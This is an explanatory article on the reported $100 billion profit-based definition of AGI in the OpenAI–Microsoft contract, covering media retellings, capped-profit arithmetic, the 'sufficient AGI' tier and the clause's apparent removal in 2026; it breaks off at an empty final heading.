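# The reported $100 billion profit definition of AGI in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract

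## What was reported in December 2024, and how was it retold?

On December 26, 2024, The Information, a subscription news site that covers the technology business, reported on a 2023 agreement between OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its main corporate backer. According to the report, the agreement said OpenAI would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) only when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. AGI has no settled meaning, but people mostly use it for AI that matches or exceeds humans across most kinds of work or thought. The definition mattered to Microsoft because some of its rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI arrived.

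In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they announced terms under which OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, took the new terms to mean that the clause was no longer in effect.

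### Why a contract came to depend on AGI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and commits to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

Large AI systems cost more than a nonprofit could easily raise, so in March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) called the structure "capped-profit". Each investor negotiated a limit on returns in advance, and anything above the limit went to the nonprofit. For the first round the limit was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Because each investor's returns were limited, the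 total that all investors could collect was limited too. The structure lasted until October 2025, when, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every shareholder moved to the same ordinary stock.

Microsoft invested $1 billion four months after the company's launch and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, a co-founder who was then OpenAI's chairman and chief technology officer, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any technology, and that licensing was meant to pay for the work on AGI. Microsoft did not take part in the first investment round, so one cannot derive the $100 billion by multiplying its first $1 billion by a hundred. Its total investment later grew to about $13 billion, but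 it still held no conventional shares. According to a brief on the site OODA Loop, written shortly after OpenAI's board fired and rehired its chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft and the other backers had a right to a share of one subsidiary's profits, up to a limit.

The phrase "pre-AGI" implied that Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI, and OpenAI later said so explicitly. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) quoted the company's web page on its structure as it stood that July, which said that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and that its licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft "only apply to pre-AGI technology". This provision, the AGI clause, was meant to protect the technology from commercial misuse, according to Reuters' *OpenAI aims more investment by removing 'AGI' clause with Microsoft* (2024). In *Leaked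 Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’*, Gizmodo's Thomas Maxwell (2024) described the worry in terms close to the charter's, writing that unlimited access to OpenAI's technology could concentrate too much power in Microsoft.

Billions of dollars in licences therefore depended on a word that OpenAI used loosely. Its announcement of Microsoft's investment described AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one person could, each to the level of a world expert. That is a different and arguably higher bar than the charter's, and a board choosing between the two descriptions would have had plenty of latitude. Microsoft stood to lose from an early declaration, so it had reason to want a measurable test. That motive is an inference, but Willison similarly argues that an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs "something a little more concrete" than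 the charter.

### The two articles

The Information ran two pieces. Amir Efrati and Stephanie Palazzolo covered negotiations between the companies in "Microsoft and OpenAI Wrangle Over Terms of Their Blockbuster Partnership". Palazzolo also wrote "Microsoft and OpenAI's Secret AGI Definition" for the site's AI newsletter. Both are behind a paywall, but the key passage is public because Willison quotes it word for word.

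The reporting describes an undisclosed agreement from the previous year. Under that agreement, AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that Microsoft and OpenAI's other earliest investors could claim. Those profits came to about $100 billion. The reporting cites documents that OpenAI distributed to investors for both the test and the figure.

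A company has strong reasons to be accurate when it tells investors how much they can collect, so the figure is fairly trustworthy. The legal wording is less certain because readers have only a journalist's paraphrase of OpenAI's description of the contract. Either OpenAI or the journalist could have introduced a phrase such as "only when".

Still, the paraphrase is quite specific. The word "ability" means that OpenAI would not have had to earn the money first, although the passage doesn't specify who would judge whether a system had that ability. "Total" suggests a sum over the life of the investments rather than an annual figure. The test counts only the profits investors could claim under their caps, not all of OpenAI's profits, since everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Taken strictly, "only when" states a necessary condition, so a system that failed the test could not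 count as AGI under the agreement, but passing it might not have been enough.

The companion article on the negotiations makes the strict reading more plausible. Slashdot's summary of it, *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* (2024), gives the $100 billion test and adds that, under the contract, AGI means AI that surpasses humans at "most economically valuable work", a phrase from the charter. Both definitions were therefore reported on the first day. Later reporting describes the profit test as a second definition, "sufficient AGI", which the companies added to a contract that already used the charter definition.

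The negotiations concerned more than AGI. OpenAI wanted to convert into a for-profit company, and according to Slashdot the two sides were arguing over the size of Microsoft's stake, its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models and its 20% share of OpenAI's revenue. Three weeks earlier, according to Reuters, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was discussing removing the AGI clause to attract more investment. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If that source was right, the clause could not have cut Microsoft off from anything OpenAI built in the following five years. Neither company gave Business Insider a comment on the story.

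OpenAI was also far from making a profit. It expected about $4 billion of revenue in 2024 and a loss of around $5 billion. In October, Cory Weinberg (2024) had reported in *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*, also for The Information, that the company's projections for investors showed no profit until 2029. Li (2024) relayed the projected figures in *OpenAI Said to See Losses Triple to $14 Billion in 2026*. They showed $44 billion of losses between 2023 and 2028, then a profit of $14 billion in 2029.

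### What the retellings changed

Readers without a subscription had to rely on summaries, some of which were based on other summaries. Within days, the carefully worded sentence about investors' maximum profits had become the simpler claim that OpenAI and Microsoft define AGI as $100 billion in profit. The simplification happened in several steps, which varied by outlet.

The most common change was to replace the ability to generate the profit with actually generating it. In *General artificial intelligence*, from the German technology publisher Heise, a model becomes AGI "as soon as" it generates at least $100 billion in profit. Slashdot wrote of "systems generating $100 billion in profits". The Verge's short post *OpenAI, Microsoft, and the $100 billion AGI question* (2024) uses the phrase "returning $100 billion or so in profits", which also omits the ability but keeps the figure approximate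 and may hint that the money goes back to investors. Maxwell kept the ability, writing of a system that "can generate" the sum.

The difference affects when OpenAI could have invoked the clause. If it must already have earned the profit, the date depends on accounts that an auditor can check, and it falls years after the technology exists. If the ability to earn it is enough, OpenAI could in principle have made its case from a forecast while still losing money, though it would have had to persuade a sceptical partner. Heise suggested that Microsoft might one day sell something equivalent to AGI that, for financial reasons, nobody was yet allowed to call AGI. That scenario follows if the profit must be earned first. It follows less clearly from the wording that Willison quotes, because a system that good might already count as able to earn the money.

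A second change turned the total into a yearly figure. *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*, from Thurrott, a news site that follows Microsoft, acknowledges that its writer could not access the original article and assumed that the $100 billion meant annual profits. It also bases the test on OpenAI's own profits, while the original passage referred to the earning power of OpenAI's systems. On that basis, it concludes that the partnership would last "basically forever".

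OpenAI's forecast profit of $14 billion for 2029 shows how much it matters whether the $100 billion is a cumulative or an annual figure. If profit stayed at $14 billion a year from 2029, it would total $100 billion in a little over seven years, ignoring earlier losses, which is a distant target for a growing company. An annual profit of $100 billion would be about seven times the 2029 forecast, a level very few companies have reached. Neither calculation quite matches the reported test, because both count the company's realised profits.

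Some retellings also changed the qualifier before the figure. The investor documents put the profits at "about" $100 billion. Several outlets wrote "at least", which is a natural way to describe a threshold. Windows Central's *A leaked document suggests OpenAI will hit AGI* describes a system that can generate "up to" $100 billion. Read literally, that is a maximum, so a system able to earn far less would also qualify. The wording is surely a mistake, since the line under the headline gives the figure with no qualifier, but "up to" appears in the headline and twice in the text.

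Most of the retellings also left out the investors' claim on profits, which was the only explanation of why the number was $100 billion. Maxwell explains a few paragraphs into the article that Microsoft and the other investors take a share of profits "until they collect $100 billion", and that the cap exists so that most of the profit eventually serves the public. But the article opens with "at least $100 billion in profits" as the secret meaning of AGI and never connects the two. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have thought that the companies had picked a round number as a measure of intelligence.

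The columnist Matt Levine had come closer to the logic in 2023, before the figure was public. In a comic sketch that Willison quotes, OpenAI's board hands the investors "a check for their capped return", says goodbye and goes back to running the organisation for humanity's benefit. A test of whether OpenAI's systems could pay off its investors in full fits that sketch fairly well.

The last change had the largest effect on how people understood the story, because it turned an added condition into the whole definition. Maxwell wrote in a subheading that "we finally have a real definition" of AGI. Thurrott wrote that the metric was profits, not intelligence, and asked why the companies had not simply tied their partnership to profits. That question is fair if profit was the only test, but much weaker if the contract also required systems that outperform people at most economically valuable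 work.

The Decoder was the exception among these outlets because it kept the capability definition and said whose returns the figure measures. It reported that the agreement defines AGI as systems that can outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, "with one key addition": they must also generate the maximum returns for early investors, around $100 billion or more. However, by saying the systems "need to generate" the returns, it too left out that they need only be able to do so, and its title presents maximum returns as the true definition. It also treats the two tests as one combined requirement, whereas Slashdot had put them in neighbouring sentences without relating them. None of the December coverage settled whether OpenAI had to pass both tests or could rely on either.

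## How did the profit test work, and where did $100 billion come from?

More detail about the profit test came out in mid-2025, when The Information, The Wall Street Journal and WIRED wrote about the contract. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* summarises The Information's account. When Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, the companies expanded the original AGI clause with a definition called "sufficient AGI". By 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure, and Microsoft was withholding its approval because it wanted the clause removed. People on either side may have had reasons to describe the contract in their own favour, and the published accounts differ on some important points.

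The contract would settle most of these differences, but the relevant part doesn't seem to be public. In 2026 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, took OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft to trial, alleging that they had betrayed the organisation's nonprofit mission. The exhibits included the companies' 36-page contract from 2019, about four years before the profit test, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a copy of a note from The Verge. No text of the 2023 agreement seems to have been released with it, so reporters' paraphrases are the main guide to the procedure. The jury didn't decide the case on the AGI terms either, finding instead that Musk had waited too long to bring his claims, as The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) reported.

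### Who decided, and on what evidence

OpenAI's board first had to determine that the company's AI was capable of generating the maximum profits investors were entitled to. The Decoder confirms that being able to earn the money was enough.

The board's forecast would have depended heavily on its assumptions. For example, a new model expected to earn $10 billion a year after costs would reach a $100 billion threshold over ten years, but would earn only $50 billion over five. The result would also have depended on how soon competitors caught up, what OpenAI charged and which costs the forecast included, so whoever chose the method would have had a lot of control over the outcome.

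Accounts differ on how much say Microsoft had in this. According to The Decoder, citing The Information, Microsoft had to approve the methodology for making the determination. According to other coverage that summer, Microsoft had to approve the finding itself, or could not unreasonably dispute it.

A right to approve the finding would have been close to a veto, since Microsoft had little reason to agree that AGI had arrived. A right to approve the method would have let Microsoft stall by rejecting every proposal, unless the companies had settled on a method in advance, in which case the board could have applied it without asking again. A rule against unreasonable disputes would have favoured OpenAI, because Microsoft would have needed grounds for its objection and a court or arbitrator might have had to judge them.

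These could also all be loose descriptions of the same clause. Commercial contracts often require one party's approval but add that the party may not unreasonably withhold it. If the clause let the board decide using a method that Microsoft could not unreasonably reject, reporters could easily have described it in all of these ways. This is a guess about the drafting, but it fits the reports better than assuming that some reporters were wrong. On any of these readings, OpenAI's board could not have declared the profit test met entirely on its own authority.

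### What Microsoft stood to lose

The consequences of passing the test are less clear. According to The Decoder's summary, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end. Other accounts from the period describe OpenAI gaining the right to sell its models through other cloud companies, or to withhold new models from Microsoft. The right to sell through other clouds is compatible with The Decoder's summary, because it is roughly what an end to exclusivity would have meant in practice. Withholding new models would have been much more serious.

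Microsoft had built Copilot and other tools on OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the trial that the company had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. Without exclusivity, Copilot would have faced rivals running on the same models. If Microsoft had also lost access to new models, Copilot would have fallen behind those rivals, and Microsoft might not have been free to build a replacement. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030.

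OpenAI may not have been able to cut Microsoft off at all. A source told The Information in December 2024 that Microsoft would get everything developed by 2030. But in mid-2025, The Information wrote that Microsoft had access through 2030 and that the "only risk" was that OpenAI's board might decide the AI could outsmart humans, after which OpenAI could move to end that access.

The trial produced some support for the earlier source. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo, while questioning Nadella, pointed out that the 2023 agreement had expanded Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology to include AGI. Molo wanted the deal to look generous to Microsoft, so his description isn't neutral, but he was putting it to the head of a company that had signed the agreement.

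These reports could be reconciled if the 2023 agreement let Microsoft keep using OpenAI's technology after AGI, and passing the profit test would have ended only its exclusivity. The power to cut Microsoft off would then have come from the older clause. This is an inference, and it doesn't explain the reports about withholding new models.

### Microsoft's $92 billion

The $100 billion figure is better documented than the test procedure, because some of the evidence for it comes from Microsoft's own files. In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the board a memo about the investment. Molo questioned Nadella about the memo in court on May 11, 2026. According to GeekWire, Smith projected a return of $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion, about seven times the amount invested. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026)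 also traces the $92 billion figure to Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023.

The $92 billion was the most that Microsoft could collect under OpenAI's capped-profit terms. Luciano-Adams gives its contractual name, "target redemption amount", meaning the total that an investor was entitled to receive. News reports call it a projection, a target or an expected return, but nothing guaranteed that OpenAI would ever earn enough to pay it. Nadella made this point when Molo remarked that the return was "not bad", telling him to write "zero" or "negative" next to the 92. Nadella confirmed the figures but said that Microsoft had also spent heavily on computing and research beyond the $13 billion, so a multiple of seven overstates what it could have earned on everything it put in.

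The Information reported the $92 billion figure for Microsoft in mid-2025, about a year before Molo brought it up in court. Because its reporters had the figure right, they had probably seen the documents or spoken to someone who had. That makes their description of "sufficient AGI" more believable, though it doesn't confirm every detail.

Some people at Microsoft thought from the start that the limits on investors' returns were very high. In July 2019 the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told colleagues by email that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies. She was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", according to court filings that GeekWire reviewed. Hood also expected that, if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from its Azure cloud business than from the capped return. A test that measured investors' capped profits would therefore have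 left out most of the gain Hood expected for Microsoft.

### From $92 billion to "about $100 billion"

Microsoft's share is just under $100 billion. The investor documents behind the December 2024 story referred to the profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, so the next step is to add the other early investors' shares.

Court documents show that the University of Michigan invested $20 million in OpenAI and had a target redemption amount of $2 billion, The Next Web reported. That matches the limit of 100 times the investment that OpenAI announced for its first round. Jennifer Pignolet of The Detroit News reported that $50 million also came from Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the Aphorism Foundation at about the same time. Her wording doesn't make clear whether each invested that amount or the two did so together. If the 100-times limit also applied to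 them, they could have claimed a combined $5 billion or $10 billion. Adding Michigan's $2 billion and Microsoft's $92 billion gives a total of $99 billion or $104 billion.

An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 allows a rough check of the $100 billion figure. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of the money that limited partners had contributed under the partnership agreement, so the others must have contributed about $176 million. At 100 times that amount, their claims would have been around $18 billion, bringing the total with Microsoft's to about $110 billion. So even if the list of named investors is incomplete, the total for this early group is still fairly near $100 billion.

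The order of payment may explain why anyone would count these investors separately. 24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan's $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026) reports that Michigan sat ahead of Microsoft in the payout structure. If OpenAI had to pay its earliest backers before Microsoft, it would have needed roughly $100 billion to pay everyone up to and including Microsoft.

A simpler explanation is that the $100 billion is a rounded figure for Microsoft's target alone, which was due to rise with inflation. If that adjustment began in 2023, two years at 3% would have taken the target from $92 billion to nearly $98 billion by the end of 2024. The Decoder's summary doesn't rule this out, since it describes the threshold as the maximum profits that investors are entitled to and then gives only Microsoft's figure. Both explanations are inferences from the arithmetic, but the one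 that adds the other early investors fits the December 2024 wording better.

The figure for all investors was much larger than Microsoft's $92 billion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk on May 7, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay every investor's target in full, according to Luciano-Adams. This number is less certain than Microsoft's because it comes from one side's expert witness, through a single news report. OpenAI called three experts to rebut Schizer's testimony on how nonprofits are usually run, ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported.

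Schizer's total included $6.08 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit, again exactly 100 times the value of its contribution, which was intellectual property valued at $60.8 million. He objected that the nonprofit would get only about 2.2% of the $275 billion while Microsoft would get about 15 times as much. The 2.2% excludes profits above the caps, which also belonged to the nonprofit.

If Schizer was right, a threshold of about $100 billion can't have covered every investor's claim. Subtracting Microsoft's and the nonprofit's shares from his total leaves about $177 billion for everyone else, around ten times what the other early investors could have claimed. Most of that presumably belonged to later investors. Limiting the test to the "earliest" investors, as the December 2024 report described it, would then have lowered the threshold by almost two-thirds.

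### A threshold that kept rising

GeekWire reported that a footnote in Smith's memo showed Microsoft's $92 billion growing by 20% a year from 2025. Luciano-Adams adds that this increase came on top of the inflation adjustment and was to continue until Microsoft had received its target.

Leaving inflation aside, the first increase would have been $18.4 billion, which is more than Microsoft's entire $13 billion investment. After four increases with no payments, the target would have reached about $191 billion:

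$92 billion × 1.2⁴ ≈ $190.8 billion

Payments from OpenAI would have slowed or reversed this growth. The trial coverage doesn't explain exactly how payments and increases interacted, so the following figures assume that the 20% applied to the unpaid balance and that OpenAI paid once at the end of each year. Under these assumptions, a balance of B becomes 1.2B − P after a payment of P at the end of the year, and shrinks only if P is more than a fifth of B.

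| Increases so far | Balance with no payments | Balance with $10 billion paid each year | Balance with $30 billion paid each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $92.0 billion | $92.0 billion | $92.0 billion |
| 1 | $110.4 billion | $100.4 billion | $80.4 billion |
| 2 | $132.5 billion | $110.5 billion | $66.5 billion |
| 3 | $159.0 billion | $122.6 billion | $49.8 billion |
| 4 | $190.8 billion | $137.1 billion | $29.7 billion |

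OpenAI would have had to pay $18.4 billion a year to keep the amount it owed from growing. At $10 billion a year, it would have paid $40 billion after four years and owed about $45 billion more than when it started. At $30 billion a year, it would have finished in the sixth year, after paying about $157 billion in total.

The $14 billion profit that OpenAI had projected for 2029 was far from enough. If the increases began in 2025 and OpenAI had paid nothing before 2029, the 2029 increase alone would have been about $38 billion, and the projected profit would have covered little more than a third of it. This comparison may be too harsh, because Microsoft also received 20% of OpenAI's revenue, and those payments might have counted towards the target.

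These financing terms affected the AGI test because the threshold was the amount investors could claim. If the threshold was $100 billion in early 2025, a system that could earn $105 billion over its lifetime would have passed. A year later, a 20% increase in Microsoft's part alone would have raised the threshold to over $118 billion, and the same system would have failed. This assumes that the test used the current amount rather than the original one, as The Decoder's remark that Microsoft's figure "is now higher" suggests.

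The increases would also have given the companies opposite interests in when OpenAI paid. The longer OpenAI took, the more Microsoft could eventually collect and the harder it became for OpenAI to show that it had reached "sufficient AGI". Schizer testified that the 20% increases also reduced the profits left for the nonprofit after OpenAI had paid the investors.

The increases were in effect for less than a year. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced the recapitalization that replaced these capped claims with ordinary shares. By then, Microsoft's target could have risen by at most one annual step, to about $110 billion before inflation.

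## How did the profit test sit beside OpenAI's charter definition?

The December 2024 coverage did not make clear whether OpenAI had to pass both tests or could rely on either. The following June, Jin (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* that the contract had two tiers. If OpenAI's board declared AGI, the company could limit Microsoft's access to its future technology. If the board declared "sufficient AGI", which Jin calls a higher tier, OpenAI could sell or license all its technology to other cloud providers.

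On this account, the "only when" in The Information's original report was too strong, because the board could have declared ordinary AGI without any profit forecast. Neither report published the clause, and they drew on different material, which may explain why they differ. The Information relied on documents written for investors, who mainly wanted to know about their payouts, while Jin spoke to people familiar with a bitter negotiation.

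### The two tests compared

The charter-based test is much better documented than the profit test because the 2019 contract is now public. It became public during Musk's lawsuit, about a week before closing arguments in May 2026, according to Lopatto and Field's live coverage for The Verge. The contract, as quoted by techyes, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is almost identical to the charter's definition, so the charter's language had legal force between the companies from the start.

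The court exhibit is a 2019 contract, so it can't show whether the companies added the profit test in 2023. The table therefore combines a definition from the exhibit with terms that come mostly from unnamed sources.

| | AGI | "Sufficient AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Whether OpenAI's systems could earn the maximum profits owed to investors |
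| Who decides | OpenAI's board | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft's agreement |
| Standard | The board's good faith | Microsoft's sign-off, on the finding or on the method |
| If the companies disagree | Microsoft can sue | OpenAI must persuade Microsoft or challenge its refusal |
| What OpenAI gains | It can limit Microsoft's access to future technology | It can sell or license its technology to other cloud providers |

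Good faith generally requires directors to honestly believe what they declare, not to be right about it, so Microsoft would have needed more than evidence that the systems fell short. Jin adds that Microsoft could easily have sued anyway and drawn OpenAI into a long legal battle. Delay alone might have helped Microsoft, because the contract ran only through 2030.

Under the profit test, if Microsoft refused to sign off, OpenAI rather than Microsoft would have had to go to court and wait.

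The harder test governed exclusivity, even though losing access to new models sounds worse for Microsoft than having to share them with Amazon or Google. Microsoft may have wanted its firmest veto over exclusivity because exclusivity sent OpenAI's customers to Azure, which Hood had expected to earn Microsoft far more than its capped return. The two tiers also help explain the conflicting reports about whether Microsoft stood to lose its exclusivity or its access.

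Both tests are economic, but the charter's test concerns the work a system can do, while the profit test concerns how much money OpenAI makes from it. A very capable system could meet the charter's definition but fail the profit test if competition forced OpenAI to sell it at close to cost. A product that made huge profits in a single industry could pass the profit test without meeting the charter's definition. "Sufficient AGI" was therefore a higher tier only if the contract also required OpenAI to meet the ordinary definition, and the published accounts don't establish that it did.

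### What the charter definition leaves open

The charter's definition reads like a standard someone could apply, but almost every term in it needs a further decision.

A system that works for a week on one instruction is more autonomous than one that needs a person to check it every hour, but the charter doesn't say where between them "highly autonomous" begins. It is also unclear whether the term refers to what a system could do alone or what its operator lets it do. A bank might require a human to approve every payment by an AI system, even if the system could handle payments reliably without one.

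The contract also changed the charter's plural "systems" to "a highly autonomous system". Taken literally, the contract requires a single system that can do most economically valuable work, while the charter would accept several specialised systems that do so together. The drafters may have meant nothing by the change, but in a lawsuit Microsoft could have argued that separate coding, research and customer-service products didn't add up to AGI.

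The charter doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform, so the board would have had to choose a comparison group and decide whether to compare quality, speed or cost. A system might write better software than a typical programmer but worse software than the best ones, or match a typical programmer at a hundredth of the price.

"Most" presumably means more than half, but that could be half of the workers or half of the wages. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 60 earn $30,000 a year and 40 earn $100,000. The first group earns $1.8 million in total and the second $4 million. An AI system that outperformed only the lower-paid group would cover 60% of the workers but 31% of the pay, so it could count as AGI if the board counted people. A system that outperformed only the higher-paid group would cover 40% of the workers but 69% of the pay, so it could count if the board used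 wages instead.

Weighting by wages makes sense if the work has to be "economically valuable", but the weights can change as AI improves. When AI makes a task cheap, people spend less on it, and a larger share of spending can go to tasks that humans still do better. If the board used current wages, OpenAI's systems might improve yet end up further from outperforming humans at "most" work. Using wages from a fixed year would avoid this, but the charter doesn't specify one. The board would also have had to decide whether unpaid work such as raising children counts, and whether a system without a body can outperform humans at most work when so much of it is physical.

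Jin reports that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that surpassed an advanced human programmer. Surpassing such a programmer is a fairly high bar for "outperforms", but programming is a small part of the economy. To reach "most economically valuable work", the board would have needed a further argument, perhaps that such an agent could write the software to automate everything else. Jin doesn't report that anyone made this argument, but under a good-faith standard the directors might only have had to believe it.

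OpenAI has also shortened the definition when it suited the context. The charter's wording has stayed the same since at least March 2019, as Willison found from an archived copy. But in an April 2025 court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans". That description leaves out autonomy, work and economic value, and is broad enough to include a chess program. It comes from the opening summary of a legal argument and probably wasn't meant to redefine anything, but Microsoft's lawyers could have quoted it in any dispute with OpenAI over the term.

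People on both sides knew that the definition was loose. Some Microsoft executives objected to the clause in 2019 because they thought it "arbitrary and unenforceable", Jin reports, but Nadella accepted it because Microsoft was so far behind on AI. In 2023 Altman admitted to the technology journalist Steven Levy that the standards were vague. By February 2025, Altman was saying that AGI was just around the corner, and Nadella was publicly calling a self-declared AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking". This history makes it more plausible that Microsoft pushed for the profit test as a firmer standard, although Jin doesn't say which company proposed it.

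### What OpenAI told the public

While the 2023 agreement was in force, OpenAI publicly described a simpler arrangement, in which its board would determine when it had "attained AGI". Fortune (2024) relayed this statement in May 2024, and it was still on OpenAI's web page that July, beside the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's licences.

For ordinary AGI, the statement about the board matches Jin's account. But OpenAI left out the second tier, "sufficient AGI". The page didn't mention that there was a profit threshold, that its size depended on what investors were owed, or that Microsoft had a say in whether OpenAI had met it. Companies rarely publish their commercial contracts, and OpenAI may have considered this tier a detail about cloud sales. Still, the page was meant to reassure people that a nonprofit board would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest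 investor, reportedly had to agree to the decision on "sufficient AGI".

The statement about licences is harder to assess. At the trial, Musk's lawyer said that the 2023 agreement had expanded Microsoft's access to include AGI. If so, OpenAI's page was wrong by July 2024. But in October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032 and "now includes models post-AGI", which suggests that the earlier rights did not cover them. The joint announcement is better evidence than an opposing lawyer's question, though the word "now" isn't enough to establish what the 2023 contract allowed.

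### The October 2025 agreement

The October 2025 agreement added the expert panel, so the board could no longer trigger the AGI terms on its own. The companies didn't announce who would choose the experts, what evidence the panel would see or which definition it would apply.

The agreement also reduced what Microsoft could lose if OpenAI declared AGI. Microsoft would still lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology at AGI. Until then, OpenAI's API, which lets other companies use its models in their software, stayed exclusive to Azure. OpenAI's revenue-share payments would end once the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft would keep its rights to the models themselves, including those built after AGI, so a verified declaration would no longer cut Copilot off from OpenAI's new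 models. Microsoft was also now free to pursue AGI on its own.

It is uncertain whether the profit test survived this agreement. The best reason to think it didn't is that the recapitalization gave investors ordinary shares, removing the caps on returns that had set the threshold. The new terms also include only one kind of AGI. The end of exclusivity, which reportedly depended on "sufficient AGI", now depends on AGI itself, so the two tiers seem to have been merged. A panel of experts would also be a strange choice if its main task were to check a profit forecast.

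A profit test could still have survived. The companies could have replaced the old formula with a fixed sum, such as $100 billion, or added a new financial condition to the definition the panel was to use. They announced that the agreement preserved "key elements" of the partnership but did not give the definition of AGI.

Four months later, on February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. The same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. They still did not reveal the definition. The companies were assuring readers that the new deals didn't change the terms announced in October 2025, so "the same" most naturally means the same as in October. The statement therefore doesn't confirm that the 2023 definition was still in place,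 because it would be true even if the companies had dropped the profit test in October.

No public document settles the question. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, Associated Press). A public prospectus might eventually include the Microsoft agreements, since companies going public in the United States generally have to file their most important contracts. Even then, OpenAI might be able to black out sensitive terms, or might file only the versions still in force. The original test most likely ended with the caps in October 2025, but this is an inference from how the test worked.

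### The end of the clause

OpenAI (2026) announced another amended agreement on April 27, 2026. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence would be non-exclusive, and OpenAI could offer all its products through any cloud provider.

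OpenAI thus negotiated the right to sell through Microsoft's competitors, which "sufficient AGI" would reportedly have given it. It no longer had to show first that its systems could earn $100 billion, or anything else. The change came after Amazon announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company.

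The April announcement never mentions AGI, so the clause's removal is an inference, though a strong one. Directions on Microsoft concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the "until AGI" condition was gone, and Willison read it the same way. The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* was slightly more cautious, calling the phrase "an apparent reference" to the clause. Field went furthest in The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, writing that there was no longer an independent panel and that OpenAI might never have to announce that it had reached AGI.

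The new terms remove the main reasons to declare AGI, since exclusivity has ended and the payments now follow a fixed schedule. In its April announcement, OpenAI didn't mention two smaller terms from the October agreement. Under one, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods could end early if the panel verified AGI. The other limited the computing power Microsoft could use to develop AGI with OpenAI's technology before OpenAI had declared AGI. Both terms probably disappeared along with the panel, but part of the AGI definition could still be in the contract.

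A July report that Microsoft and OpenAI had "revised their partnership again" was almost certainly a late retelling of the April agreement. Malik (2026) published the report, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, on the Pakistani news site ProPakistani on July 28. It cites no new statement from either company, and every contract change it describes matches April's, from the non-exclusive licence through 2032 to the capped payments through 2030. On August 7, an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (Lu, 2026), described the April update and mentioned no later one.

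## Is profit a sensible way to define AGI?

Critics in December 2024 mostly thought profit was a poor way to define AGI. Thurrott called the definition "patently ludicrous" and argued that AGI is a technical term, so people can prove or disprove a claim to it by using the system. Neowin's *Microsoft and OpenAI redefine the meaning of AGI* also criticized it, because the term typically means AI that can do as broad a range of tasks as humans can. Both judged the test as a general definition of AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft needed it only to settle when Microsoft would lose certain rights, and it could work for that purpose even if it were useless to scientists.

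### When capability and profit come apart

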